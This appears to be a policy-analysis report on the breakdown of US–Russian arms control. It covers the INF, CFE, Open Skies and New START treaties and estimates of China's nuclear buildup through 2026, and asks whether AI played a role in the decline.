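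#### A two-party ban in a world with many missile powers

Ivanov and Trump both complained because each thought his country was giving up weapons that others were free to build. A Russian deputy defence minister said in 2014 that almost 30 countries had such missiles, most close to Russia. This explanation covers both governments and accounts for the failed attempt to widen the treaty in 2007.

The imbalance in missile forces explains Russia's choice of targets less well. Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of Russia's general staff, said in 2014 that the missiles would let Russia target cities in Poland, Romania and the Baltic region, and so "cool the heads" of their leaders. None of those countries had a missile force that Russia needed to match. The imbalance was also not new, since China already had missiles of this range when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. China's force had grown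 since, but that does not explain why Russia built the missile in secret when it could have withdrawn from the treaty with six months' notice.

Of the three causes, Russian cheating probably did the most damage, because it began first and lost the treaty its defenders in NATO. China and Bolton help explain why Trump decided in October 2018 to leave rather than keep holding meetings. The spread of missiles to other countries made both governments less willing to compromise. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* judged that neither government made a serious effort to save the treaty after October 2018, though that slightly undervalues Russia's offer in January 2019. It is impossible to know whether Trump would have left if Russia had complied, but Bolton would surely have urged him to.

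None of these explanations depends on AI. Russia was testing the missile four years before the breakthrough in deep learning, so its part in the breakdown belongs to the baseline. The American decision to withdraw came a year after the Pentagon started Project Maven, so the dates alone do not rule out AI as a cause. But the American and Russian statements do not mention it. The closest they come is Russia's complaint about armed drones, which human pilots flew by remote control.

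### A check against two other treaties

The CFE and Open Skies treaties covered other subjects and also did not survive, which suggests that the trouble was not specific to intermediate-range missiles.

The CFE Treaty of 1990 gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, equal ceilings on heavy conventional weapons in Europe. The Warsaw Pact dissolved the next year, and several of its members later joined NATO. In 1999 the parties signed a new version with a limit for each country, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped observing the original treaty in December 2007, citing NATO's expansion and the delay in ratification. It formally withdrew in November 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and NATO members suspended their participation.

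Under the Open Skies Treaty, more than 30 countries let one another photograph their territory from the air. The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would withdraw, complaining that Russia had restricted flights near its border with Georgia and over Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Most European members agreed that Russia was breaking the rules but wanted to stay in the treaty. Russia left in December 2021, after it failed to get assurances that the remaining members would not pass their photographs to the United States.

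China had no part in either dispute, so an American wish to counter China cannot explain all three cases. In all three, Russia stopped obeying rules it disliked, and in two of them the United States responded by leaving the treaty. CFE, like the INF Treaty, also remained in force after the conditions it was written for had changed, although for CFE the change was in the two alliances rather than in other countries' missile forces.

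This makes it more likely that the cause was broader than one type of missile, and the worsening relationship between Russia and NATO is the obvious candidate. However, the three cases are not independent tests, because the same governments were involved each time and a broken promise under one treaty made the next treaty harder to defend.

### Missiles since 2019

When the treaty ended, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2019) promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin also proposed inspections that would have let the United States check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad and let Russia check the launchers in Romania and Poland. This was close to the trade that American officials had refused in Geneva. In early 2022 Washington said it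 was willing to discuss limits on these missiles and some openness about the launchers, but it broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine.

Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) lists the American deployments that Moscow gave as its reasons, including Typhon's visits to the Philippines and Australia. Russia already had four battalions of the 9M729 by 2019, before those deployments, and possibly added a fifth later. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Dnipro, Ukraine.

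A gap in the treaty may have helped Russia develop the Oreshnik. In 1988 American senators asked whether the Soviet Union could test a missile once beyond 5,500 km, so that it counted as intercontinental, and then aim it at Europe. Reagan's officials conceded that it could, at least if the payload stayed the same. In 2012 Russia flew a missile called the RS-26 about 5,800 km, and its next two flights covered only about 2,050 km. The US government never declared the RS-26 a violation. It says Russia developed the Oreshnik from that missile.

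In December 2025 the Russian Defence Ministry announced that an Oreshnik unit was on combat duty in Belarus (TRT World, *Russia deploys its newest Oreshnik missile system on combat duty in Belarus*). *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis et al., 2025) had used satellite images to identify the likely base, an old airfield five kilometres from the Russian border. It estimated that the missile can carry up to six nuclear warheads about 3,500 km. The missile could already reach most of Europe from western Russia, so basing it five kilometres over the border adds almost nothing to its reach. The deployment looks more like a political signal to NATO and a way to tie Belarus closer to Russia.

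It remains unclear how much of the system is there. Belarusian railway workers opposed to the government traced a 54-wagon military train to the base in late December 2025 but could not tell whether it carried missiles or only support equipment, according to Dziennik.pl's *Łukaszenka i Putin będą wściekli. Białoruska opozycja dotarła do ściśle tajnych informacji*. By mid-May 2026 they had seen no more such trains. In September, Ukraine's intelligence chief said that parts of the brigade equipped with the Oreshnik were in Belarus, according to Murdoch's *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus* (2026). Belarus Partisan's *Oreshnik Missile in Belarus* (2026) still treated parts of the story as disputed at the end of November.

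The American deployment in Germany has not happened. In July 2024 the United States and Germany agreed that a US Army unit with Tomahawks would begin temporary deployments there in 2026. In May 2026 the Trump administration dropped the plan and ordered 5,000 troops out of the country. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Striking reversal* describes the troop cut as punishment for Chancellor Friedrich Merz's criticism of American policy on Iran. Russia, which had wanted the missiles kept out of Germany, made no concessions in return.

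Reuters' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026) reported in July that Germany now plans to buy its own Tomahawk missiles and station them on German soil. The first may not arrive until 2031, according to internal documents described in Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026). The United States has fired at least 1,000 Tomahawks at Iran and will want to refill its own stocks first. Six European countries are also developing long-range missiles together. German officials would not say in May whether any would be ready before 2030, according to Defense News' *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown* (2026).

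American missile launchers reached Asia sooner. The Army took Typhon to the Philippines for exercises in 2024 and to Australia in July 2025. That same month it also sent its new hypersonic missile to Australia, the weapon's first deployment abroad. That order fits the view that China was a real motive for leaving the treaty. But Esper had said he wanted missiles in Asia quickly, and the first Typhon arrived almost five years later.

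## Case record: New START, 2010 to 2026

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It ran for ten years, the United States and Russia extended it for five more, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Neither country withdrew from it, whereas the United States had withdrawn from the ABM and INF treaties. But the treaty had barely worked for years before it expired, because inspections had stopped in 2020 and data exchanges in 2023. The case therefore raises two questions: why the treaty decayed while it was in force, and why the two governments never negotiated a replacement.

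### Limits, inspections and gaps

The treaty capped deployed warheads at 1,550, deployed missiles and bombers at 700, and launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, at 800. The third limit counted non-deployed launchers such as empty silos and the tubes of a submarine under repair. Without it, a government could have kept hundreds of empty silos and filled them soon after leaving the treaty. The two sides had seven years to meet the limits, and each could choose its own mix of weapons, according to the text in *New START Treaty*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit. Both announced they had met the limits by February 2018.

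The treaty counted the warheads actually on each missile but counted each bomber as one warhead. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the number was arbitrary, since a bomber can carry 16 to 20 weapons. A fleet of 60 bombers therefore counted as 60 warheads although it could carry about 1,000.

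Twice a year, each government declared how many warheads it had deployed at each missile base and submarine base. Between declarations, it notified the other side when weapons moved or changed status. For example, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch for it. Every missile had a unique identifying number.

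Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Eight were at sites with only non-deployed weapons. The other ten were at working bases, where the hosts first declared the number of warheads on every missile present. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them.

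Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, inspectors choosing at random would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If Russia had overloaded only one in fifty, the chance would have been 18 per cent. Inspections were therefore a good deterrent to large-scale cheating but were unlikely to catch a small excess in any one year.

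Both sides still valued the inspections and used almost every visit the treaty gave them. Michael McFaul, Obama's adviser on Russia during the negotiations, writes in *The Tragic End of the New START Treaty* that the two countries had carried out 328 inspections by the time the visits stopped. At 18 inspections a year each, they would have reached 324 in nine years.

The treaty did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. When the Senate approved the treaty in 2010, it insisted that the administration seek a further agreement on these weapons. Like earlier treaties, New START did not limit stored warheads. It also did not limit most of the novel weapons that Putin presented in 2018. A party could raise a new kind of weapon in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which handled disputes, but the other party did not have to accept limits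 on it. The treaty did not limit missile defences either, although the parties acknowledged in the preamble that these were connected to offensive weapons.

### From pandemic to suspension

New START nearly expired on its original end date, 5 February 2021. For three years, President Donald Trump's first administration held few constructive talks on the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The administration also tried to bring in China, which refused. In late 2020 it offered Russia a short extension in return for a freeze on warheads and new verification measures, and Russia said no. President Joe Biden then agreed to the full five-year extension on 3 February 2021.

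The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them restart. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Putin said he could not let Americans inspect Russian nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies openly wanted Moscow's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. Liang and Kimball report that he set two conditions for returning: the United States had to end its support for Ukraine, and Britain and France had to join arms control talks.

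The United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw with three months' notice but had no provision for suspension. The United States stayed in the treaty but responded by withholding its own data starting in March 2023 and its notifications starting in June. After that, little of the treaty remained in effect except the numerical limits, which Russia had promised to keep.

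American officials could no longer be sure that Russia was keeping to the treaty's limits. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) stated with high confidence that Russia had not gone far over them in 2024. But Russia had probably been close to 1,550 warheads for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded that number at times. The department called this a serious concern but did not find that Russia's conduct threatened American security. It also acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty, which fits the arithmetic above.

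The finding is more reassuring than it may look. For two years Russia had kept roughly to a limit that nobody could verify by inspection, while the United States was arming Ukraine against it. Russia could have deployed hundreds more warheads and apparently did not. Cost may explain this as well as good faith, since Russia was spending heavily on the war and had planned its forces around the treaty's limits.

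On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections. It also required Washington not to upset the balance between the two forces, in particular by building up its missile defences. This condition conflicted with Golden Dome, the missile defence programme Trump had ordered eight months earlier. Trump told a reporter that the proposal sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered.

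### Why Moscow stopped keeping nuclear talks separate

For decades Washington and Moscow tried to keep nuclear negotiations separate from their other disputes, a practice diplomats call compartmentalisation. The rationale is that nuclear war would be so destructive that rivals most need limits on their weapons when relations are worst. The practice never worked perfectly, and the United States shelved ratification of SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But New START survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Both countries kept cutting their forces for four more years, and inspections continued until the pandemic.

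Russian officials came to see separating arms control from other disputes as a way for Washington to get what it wanted without giving anything in return. In 2023 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained to the Russian news agency TASS that it meant singling out the issues that interested the United States and excluding Russia's. If the United States wants inspections more than Russia does, a separate nuclear deal gives up something that Moscow might have traded for concessions on Ukraine or NATO. Refusing to separate the subjects lets Moscow ask for those concessions, but the tactic failed because Washington did not make them. The Biden administration went on arming Ukraine, and in June 2023 it offered nuclear talks without conditions (Madhani, 2023, *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*). The offer led to no negotiations.

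The United States had not consistently kept arms control separate from other disputes either. Under Biden, it held three meetings with Russia on strategic stability, then broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine. China likewise suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

Russia's rejection was less complete than Ryabkov made it sound. Moscow ended the inspections, which the Americans valued, but kept the limits, which also restrained American forces. Putin's September 2025 offer set no conditions about Ukraine. Two days before the treaty expired, Ryabkov said that dialogue on strategic stability would require "far-reaching shifts" in American policy towards Russia as a whole. These positions suggest that Moscow would observe limits informally while relations were bad, but wanted a political settlement before it would negotiate a treaty or let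 inspectors back in.

### The expiry and the Geneva speech

In the treaty's last days, American and Russian officials discussed it in Abu Dhabi, where they were meeting about Ukraine. The news site Axios reported that they had considered observing the treaty's limits informally for another six months while they negotiated, though neither president had approved the idea. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said both sides saw the need to start talks soon, but he found it hard to imagine an informal extension. The White House spokeswoman said "Not to my knowledge" when asked whether there was an agreement to keep to the treaty's terms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends*. The two countries agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which had lapsed in 2021.

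Hours after New START expired, Trump wrote that it was badly negotiated and that his experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". On 11 February, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the old limits only as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, gave the fullest American explanation in Geneva on 6 February. His speech is in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He noted that the treaty could not lawfully be extended again because it allowed only one extension, but he also said a further extension would have been a mistake. New START covered almost all of America's deployed nuclear weapons, only a fraction of Russia's stockpile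 and none of China's. He wanted the next agreement to cover every Russian nuclear weapon and address China's growing arsenal. In the meantime, the United States could expand its forces, build new shorter-range weapons and deploy warheads from storage if the president ordered it.

DiNanno called the expiry the end of American "unilateral restraint". That is a fair description where China is concerned, since it had accepted no limits. It is also fair for shorter-range weapons, which the American and Russian presidents had promised in 1991 and 1992 to cut without a treaty, because he accused Russia of breaking its promise. It is a poor description of the strategic weapons New START covered, because his own department had found no large Russian breach. The old promises help explain why Washington was in no hurry to accept another unverified one.

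*Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires* (Albertson, 2026) notes that the Senate asked for a further agreement in 2010 and that the United States and Russia failed to negotiate one in the ten years before Biden's extension. The two obvious reasons why there was no successor, the war in Ukraine and China's nuclear expansion, came rather late. Russia launched its full-scale invasion a year after the extension, and the public learned of China's three new missile fields in 2021. Both made an existing failure harder to repair. The war ended the working relationship between the United States and Russia, and China's expansion gave many Americans a reason not to want another treaty with Russia alone.

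AI does not appear in DiNanno's long list of objections or in the reasons Putin gave for the suspension. The Federation of American Scientists says both countries may now invest more in AI because the treaty is gone, which would make that investment a consequence of the expiry rather than a cause. These statements do not rule out AI as a cause, however, because the treaty declined in the same years that both militaries were adopting AI.

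### Where the talks stood in autumn 2026

American officials met the Russians in Geneva on 23 February to discuss a treaty with more members and planned to meet the Chinese the next day, according to *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the agency's report by the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg. No negotiation followed. On 1 October Putin said he was ready to return to talks on strategic weapons, but Moscow had received no answer to its proposals. On 20 October Peskov called for urgent talks. The same day Ryabkov said there was no dialogue with Washington and Russia did not see the conditions for one, according to the newspaper Vedomosti. Officials met only occasionally, on the margins of international conferences.

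Peskov and Ryabkov can both be right if Russia wants talks but not on the terms available. Or Peskov may have been speaking to foreign audiences while Ryabkov was describing the facts. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement.

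The larger difficulty is that Washington insists on including China's weapons, while Moscow insists on including Britain's and France's. Moscow's case got stronger in March, when President Emmanuel Macron said that France would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size, as VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* recounts. China said in February that it would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" and that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. Each of these demands is defensible, but together they turn a bargain between two governments into one among five, with arsenals of very different sizes.

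Trump has wavered on the American demand to include China. In January he told The New York Times that he would make a deal with Russia without China. His officials then spent February arguing for talks with several countries.

Michael Albertson of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who took part in the New START negotiations, thinks the American demands have a deeper flaw. Washington has said what it wants included but not what it would give in return, or how an agreement would solve the problem. A treaty that gave China equal limits would let it build up to the American level. Persuading China to stop building now would require far more than anyone in Washington has offered. Russia would also want a lot in return for giving up its lead in shorter-range weapons. Albertson suspects that some of these demands may make an agreement impossible, whether or not anyone intends that.

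### Has either side gone over the old limits?

There is no good public evidence that either the United States or Russia has exceeded New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' estimates for both countries are above 1,550, but they include the weapons stored at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted one warhead per bomber. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites the federation's estimate that Russia had about 1,718 deployed warheads in 2025. The federation's figures for the United States in February 2026, reported in Interfax's *Ядерный арсенал США на февраль 2026 года оценили в 3,7 тыс. боеголовок* (2026), come to about 1,670, with 1,370 on missiles and 300 at bomber bases. The United States has fewer than 100 nuclear bombers, so its total under the treaty's rule would be below 1,470. Russia's figure also includes bomber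 weapons, so it does not prove a breach.

Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) makes the most specific claim of a change. It reported on 10 February that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. To comply with New START, the Navy had closed four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines. Reopening all of them would make room for 56 more missiles. The work may have begun, but it would be surprising if missiles were already in the tubes only five days after the treaty expired. Congress had provided $62 million for the conversion starting on 1 March, and the Federation of American Scientists expected it to take months or even years. A few extra missiles would not necessarily break the old limits, which applied to the whole force.

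The Air Force's Global Strike Command told reporters that it could put more warheads on its land-based missiles and return 30 converted B-52 bombers to nuclear duty if ordered to, according to Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*. The Air Force has not said that it has done either.

Outsiders would probably notice if either country deployed many more warheads, because that would take months of work at known bases, but they could easily miss a small increase. If the State Department could not tell whether Russia was a few warheads over the limit in 2024, private analysts cannot be sure about either country now. Lavrov has promised that Russia will observe the limits only as long as the United States does, but Moscow no longer has inspectors or American data to check.

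### What the expiry cost

The Federation of American Scientists regards New START's expiry as a dangerous loss. Both countries had planned their new weapons assuming the other would stay within the limits. Without that assurance, each will prepare for the worst and may enlarge its force to match the buildup it fears from the other. That would give China another reason to refuse limits of its own.

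In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), Michael Elliott, who represented the American joint chiefs of staff in the negotiations, described how this happens inside a government. As good information runs out, intelligence agencies replace a narrow estimate of the other side's forces with a wide range, and commanders then ask for enough weapons to cover the high end. McFaul, who calls the expiry tragic, expects the agencies to ask for much more money as well, to find out by other means what inspectors used to see. He also worries about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and the nuclear powers promised to reduce theirs.

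Some of these losses happened long before the treaty expired in February 2026. American inspectors had not visited a Russian base since 2020, and Russia had sent no data since early 2023. The expiry ended the legal limits and a promise not to interfere with the satellites that each side uses to watch the other. Losing that promise may matter more in a crisis, because if a warning satellite stops working, its owner now has more reason to suspect that an attack is coming.

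Others think the treaty should have ended sooner. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued, in a statement quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), that Russia's conduct had left the United States a choice between binding itself alone and trying something new. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies makes the case in more detail in the center's *Three Truths About the End of New START*. She argues that arms control is a product of its time, and that this treaty came out of a brief improvement in relations around 2010. Since then Russia's nuclear-capable systems have grown by an average of 22 per cent and China's intercontinental land-based missiles by 88 per cent, while America's have fallen by 11 per cent. She wants the United States to make its force more varied and somewhat larger, without a massive build-up, and to pursue a new kind of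 arms control led by Trump himself.

Her figures show clearly that New START did nothing to restrain China, but they are weaker evidence that it put the United States at a disadvantage against Russia. The treaty was meant to reduce American launchers, so their decline was expected, and Russia's strategic forces were subject to the same limits. Counts of missiles and bombers are also a poor guide to the number of warheads.

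This dispute is mostly about whether the United States has to aim at China's new missiles. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, wants a modest upload of warheads because China's expansion is adding targets. If China builds 100 new silos and American planners assign two warheads to each, they need 200 more warheads, which under a fixed limit must come from those aimed at Russia. On this reasoning, a limit of 1,550 warheads was enough for one large rival but not for two. But this holds only if American strategy depends on counterforce. If the United States just needs to be able to retaliate after any attack, its submarines at sea can do that however many silos China builds.

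Even on Long's view, the advantage might not last. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, asks why Russia and China wouldn't add warheads in response, leaving the United States with the same problem. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned senators that if a race began, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could.

In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, Albertson (2026) proposes a five-year treaty with Russia that would keep inspections and could be extended for another five years. It would set no limits on weapon numbers, or limits safely above the old ones, so that the United States could respond to China. In return, the two sides would share much more data, covering all warheads, including stored and shorter-range ones, and inspectors could visit storage sites. The treaty would also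 cover Russia's novel strategic weapons. The United States could withdraw if China expanded its arsenal too far, and Russia could withdraw if the United States expanded its missile defences too far.

Albertson's proposal has the great advantage of removing the number on which the two governments are least likely to agree. It also deals with the problem Elliott described. Albertson admits that Moscow may not accept it soon. It is hard to see why Moscow would, since he is asking Russia to admit inspectors to its warhead stores without offering a firm limit on American forces in exchange. Russia has refused since 2022 to admit inspectors even to its missile bases, and in 2025 it offered limits without inspections.

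The Federation of American Scientists thinks American and Russian inspectors are unlikely to visit each other's bases soon. It has suggested relying on satellites instead, with each country making its weapons easier for the other to see. Analysts can count silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers in satellite images, but not the warheads inside a missile. An agreement verified this way would probably have to limit launchers rather than warheads, as SALT I did in 1972.

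## Satellite images, intelligence estimates and Chinese texts on China's buildup

The United States wants any successor to New START to address China's nuclear weapons, but China has never said how many it has. Outside researchers put its stockpile at about 620 warheads in January 2026, a little more than twice their figure for 2019. If Chinese leaders chose this expansion before AI mattered to military planners, then the expansion and the trouble it has caused for treaties between only the United States and Russia would have arisen without AI.

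### How outsiders count warheads

Satellite images do not show the warheads inside a missile, so analysts start with the launchers. In 2021, several non-governmental groups found three large fields of missile silos under construction in the deserts of northern China. There are about 120 silos near Yumen, 110 near Hami and 90 near Ordos, according to Dnevnik.hr's *Zastrašujući razmjer kineskog nuklearnog arsenala*, and Western analysts had previously known of only about 20 in the whole country. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that China is also building about 30 silos in mountains farther east, bringing the number of new silos to around 350.

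A silo may be empty, though. In its annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, the Pentagon judged that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the 320 desert silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, wrote that his team at the Federation of American Scientists had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this. He thought the Pentagon might be relying on informants or intercepted communications. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* attributes a figure of "hundreds" to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), but the institute's yearbook cites only the Pentagon's number. Even a loaded silo may not work. The Pentagon mentioned silo lids that malfunctioned because of corruption in military procurement.

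The next step is to assign warheads to the launchers. In SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, generally assume one warhead for each launcher with a nuclear role. They make exceptions for two missiles that can carry several, with up to five on the DF-5B and up to three on the DF-41. Their estimate for January 2026 breaks down like this:

| Weapon | Launchers | Warheads |
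|---|---|---|
| DF-31B long-range missiles in the new desert silos | 320 | 150 |
| Older DF-5 long-range missiles in silos | 23 | 71 |
| Long-range missiles on road vehicles (DF-31A, DF-31AG and DF-41) | 132 | 188 |
| DF-26 intermediate-range missiles on road vehicles | 300 | 100 |
| JL-3 missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 |
| H-6N bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads stored for missiles close to entering service | – | 19 |
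| Total | 867 | 620 |

Several of these numbers are judgements. The DF-26, for example, can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and Kristensen and Korda assume that a third of the launchers have a nuclear role. If the true share were half, China would have about 50 more warheads, which is over twice as many as they think it added in 2025.

The supply of plutonium and highly enriched uranium provides a rough check, because a country cannot build warheads without them. China stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1987 and plutonium in 1991. The yearbook puts its military stocks at about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium, give or take 0.6 tonnes. That is about 4.7 kg of plutonium per warhead for 620 warheads, or 2.9 kg for 1,000. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg and modern designs need less, but governments keep the exact amounts secret,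 so it is unclear whether China's existing plutonium is enough for 1,000 warheads.

New plutonium could remove this limit. China is building two fast breeder reactors at Xiapu, which the Pentagon expects to produce weapons-grade plutonium. Korda thinks recent satellite images suggest the first may already be running. China has also finished two plants near Jinta to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, each designed to process 200 tonnes of it a year. Ordinary power-reactor fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium after use, so one plant working at full capacity could separate about two tonnes a year, more than two-thirds of the present military stock. But such plants often run far below capacity, and weapon designers prefer a purer grade than power reactors normally produce.

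Experts disagree about how much China's shortage of fissile material matters. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment doubted in 2021 that China had already decided to restart production for weapons, as Bugos (2021) reported in *Pentagon Sees Faster Chinese Nuclear Expansion*. Zhang (2026) writes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that fissile material is a weaker constraint than people often assume. China could settle part of the disagreement by declaring its civilian plutonium, but its last declaration covered its holdings at the end of 2016.

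The Pentagon uses secret intelligence in its estimates, which may make them better, but nobody outside the government can check how it reached them. In December 2025, for instance, it wrote that China had produced warheads more slowly in 2024 than in earlier years, but it gave no reason.

### The count since 2019

Zhang estimates that China had about 290 warheads in 2019. The Federation of American Scientists estimated 350 in 2021, and SIPRI estimated 600 in January 2025 and 620 a year later. The Pentagon's estimates rose from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024. China's arsenal has roughly doubled by the non-government estimates and tripled by the Pentagon's.

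The Pentagon's and outside researchers' estimates of China's warheads now nearly agree, so the dispute about how fast China has been building is largely about how many it had at the start. The Pentagon may have missed some warheads in 2020, and the outside researchers may also have included warheads for missiles not yet in service.

The agreement among estimates of China's current arsenal is weaker confirmation than it seems. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda lead the work behind both the SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists estimates, so the two are not independent. Kristensen and Korda also use the Pentagon's reports to judge which Chinese missiles are operational.

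Even the same researchers can publish different totals. In July 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated that China had about 600 warheads, with more in production for future weapons. This is 20 fewer than SIPRI's figure for January, probably because SIPRI counts the 19 warheads in the last row of the table, although their missiles are not quite ready. The lower figure does not mean that China dismantled any warheads.

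China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from its missiles. SIPRI estimates that China may have deployed about 34, compared with roughly 1,800 each for the United States and Russia. The estimate is uncertain. It rests partly on Pentagon reports of mobile missile units exercising at high readiness, and partly on what American officials have said privately about Chinese submarines carrying nuclear weapons on patrol. If the estimate is right, China has begun to abandon its long-standing practice of keeping warheads and missiles apart in peacetime.

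### Will China have 1,000 warheads by 2030?

In 2020 the Pentagon expected China's stockpile to at least double over the next decade, to a little over 400 warheads by 2030. China passed that level years early. In 2021 the Pentagon raised its forecast to 700 warheads by 2027 and 1,000 by 2030, and it repeated the 1,000-warhead forecast in a December 2025 report. That report was still its latest in November 2026, according to El Cronista.

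China would have to add 380 warheads to go from 620 in January 2026 to 1,000 by 2030. That is 76 a year if "by 2030" means by the end of that year, or 95 a year if it means by the start. SIPRI's estimate rose by only about 20 in 2025, and at that rate China would not reach 1,000 until 2045.

One slow year is poor evidence of a trend, however. SIPRI's estimate had risen by about 100 warheads, or a fifth, the year before, and its annual changes partly reflect when analysts decide that a group of missiles has become operational. The estimate has risen by an average of about 47 warheads a year since 2019. At that rate, China would have roughly 855 at the end of 2030. China would have to build much faster than its recent average to meet the forecast, though no faster than in its best year.

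The launchers for such a force mostly exist or are under construction. Putting one warhead on a missile in each of the 320 desert silos would take 170 more warheads than SIPRI now assigns to them, bringing China's total to 790. The Pentagon expects China to have about 50 modernised silos for the DF-5. If each of those held a missile with five warheads as well, the total would reach 969. This assumption is generous, because at least one version of the DF-5 appears to carry a single large warhead. But the calculation shows that China would not need hundreds more silos to reach 1,000 warheads.

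Korda considers the 2030 forecast increasingly plausible. The slowdown and the uncertain plutonium supply make the date harder to believe than the figure of 1,000 warheads, and few people on either side of the argument would be surprised if China had that many in the early 2030s.

The Pentagon has been less consistent in its longer-range projections. Its 2022 report projected that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035 if it kept up its pace, but the Pentagon has not published that figure since. Asked why in December 2024, an American defence official said that China might still be deciding what it wanted by 2035. He added that he still expected growth "in line with the previous estimates", as Kuramitsu (2025) reported in *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing*.

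### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

Hui Zhang, a researcher at Harvard, uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China's leaders have always sized their nuclear force against whichever country they considered the main threat. In 1965, when they feared both superpowers, they approved four missiles with targets ranging from the Soviet Far East to the continental United States. After Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on the border in 1969, the leaders concentrated on the Soviet Union. In the 1980s they judged that they could hit back at Soviet cities, and they stopped expanding the force. It could barely threaten the United States, which was then almost an ally.

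China stopped producing uranium for weapons in 1987 and plutonium in 1991, which supports this account. A government trying to match the superpowers would hardly have stopped while each of them had many thousands of warheads.

According to Zhang, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and set the scale of the new force during President Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. Beijing feared that accurate American weapons could destroy most of its missiles on the ground and missile defences could stop the rest.

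Although silos are fixed targets that any satellite can find, building many of them helps because an attacker needs more warheads to attack them. At two warheads per silo, the United States would need 640 to attack all 320, over 40 per cent of the 1,550 it could deploy under New START. The 20 or so older silos would have required only about 40. An attacker who cannot tell which silos are empty has to target them all.

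China can protect the missiles further by preparing to fire them before an attack arrives. The Pentagon says Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of its launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. A missile from the American heartland takes about half an hour to arrive, so Chinese leaders might have around 25 minutes to decide whether to fire. Being ready to fire on warning makes a successful first strike against China less likely, but a false alarm could start a war.

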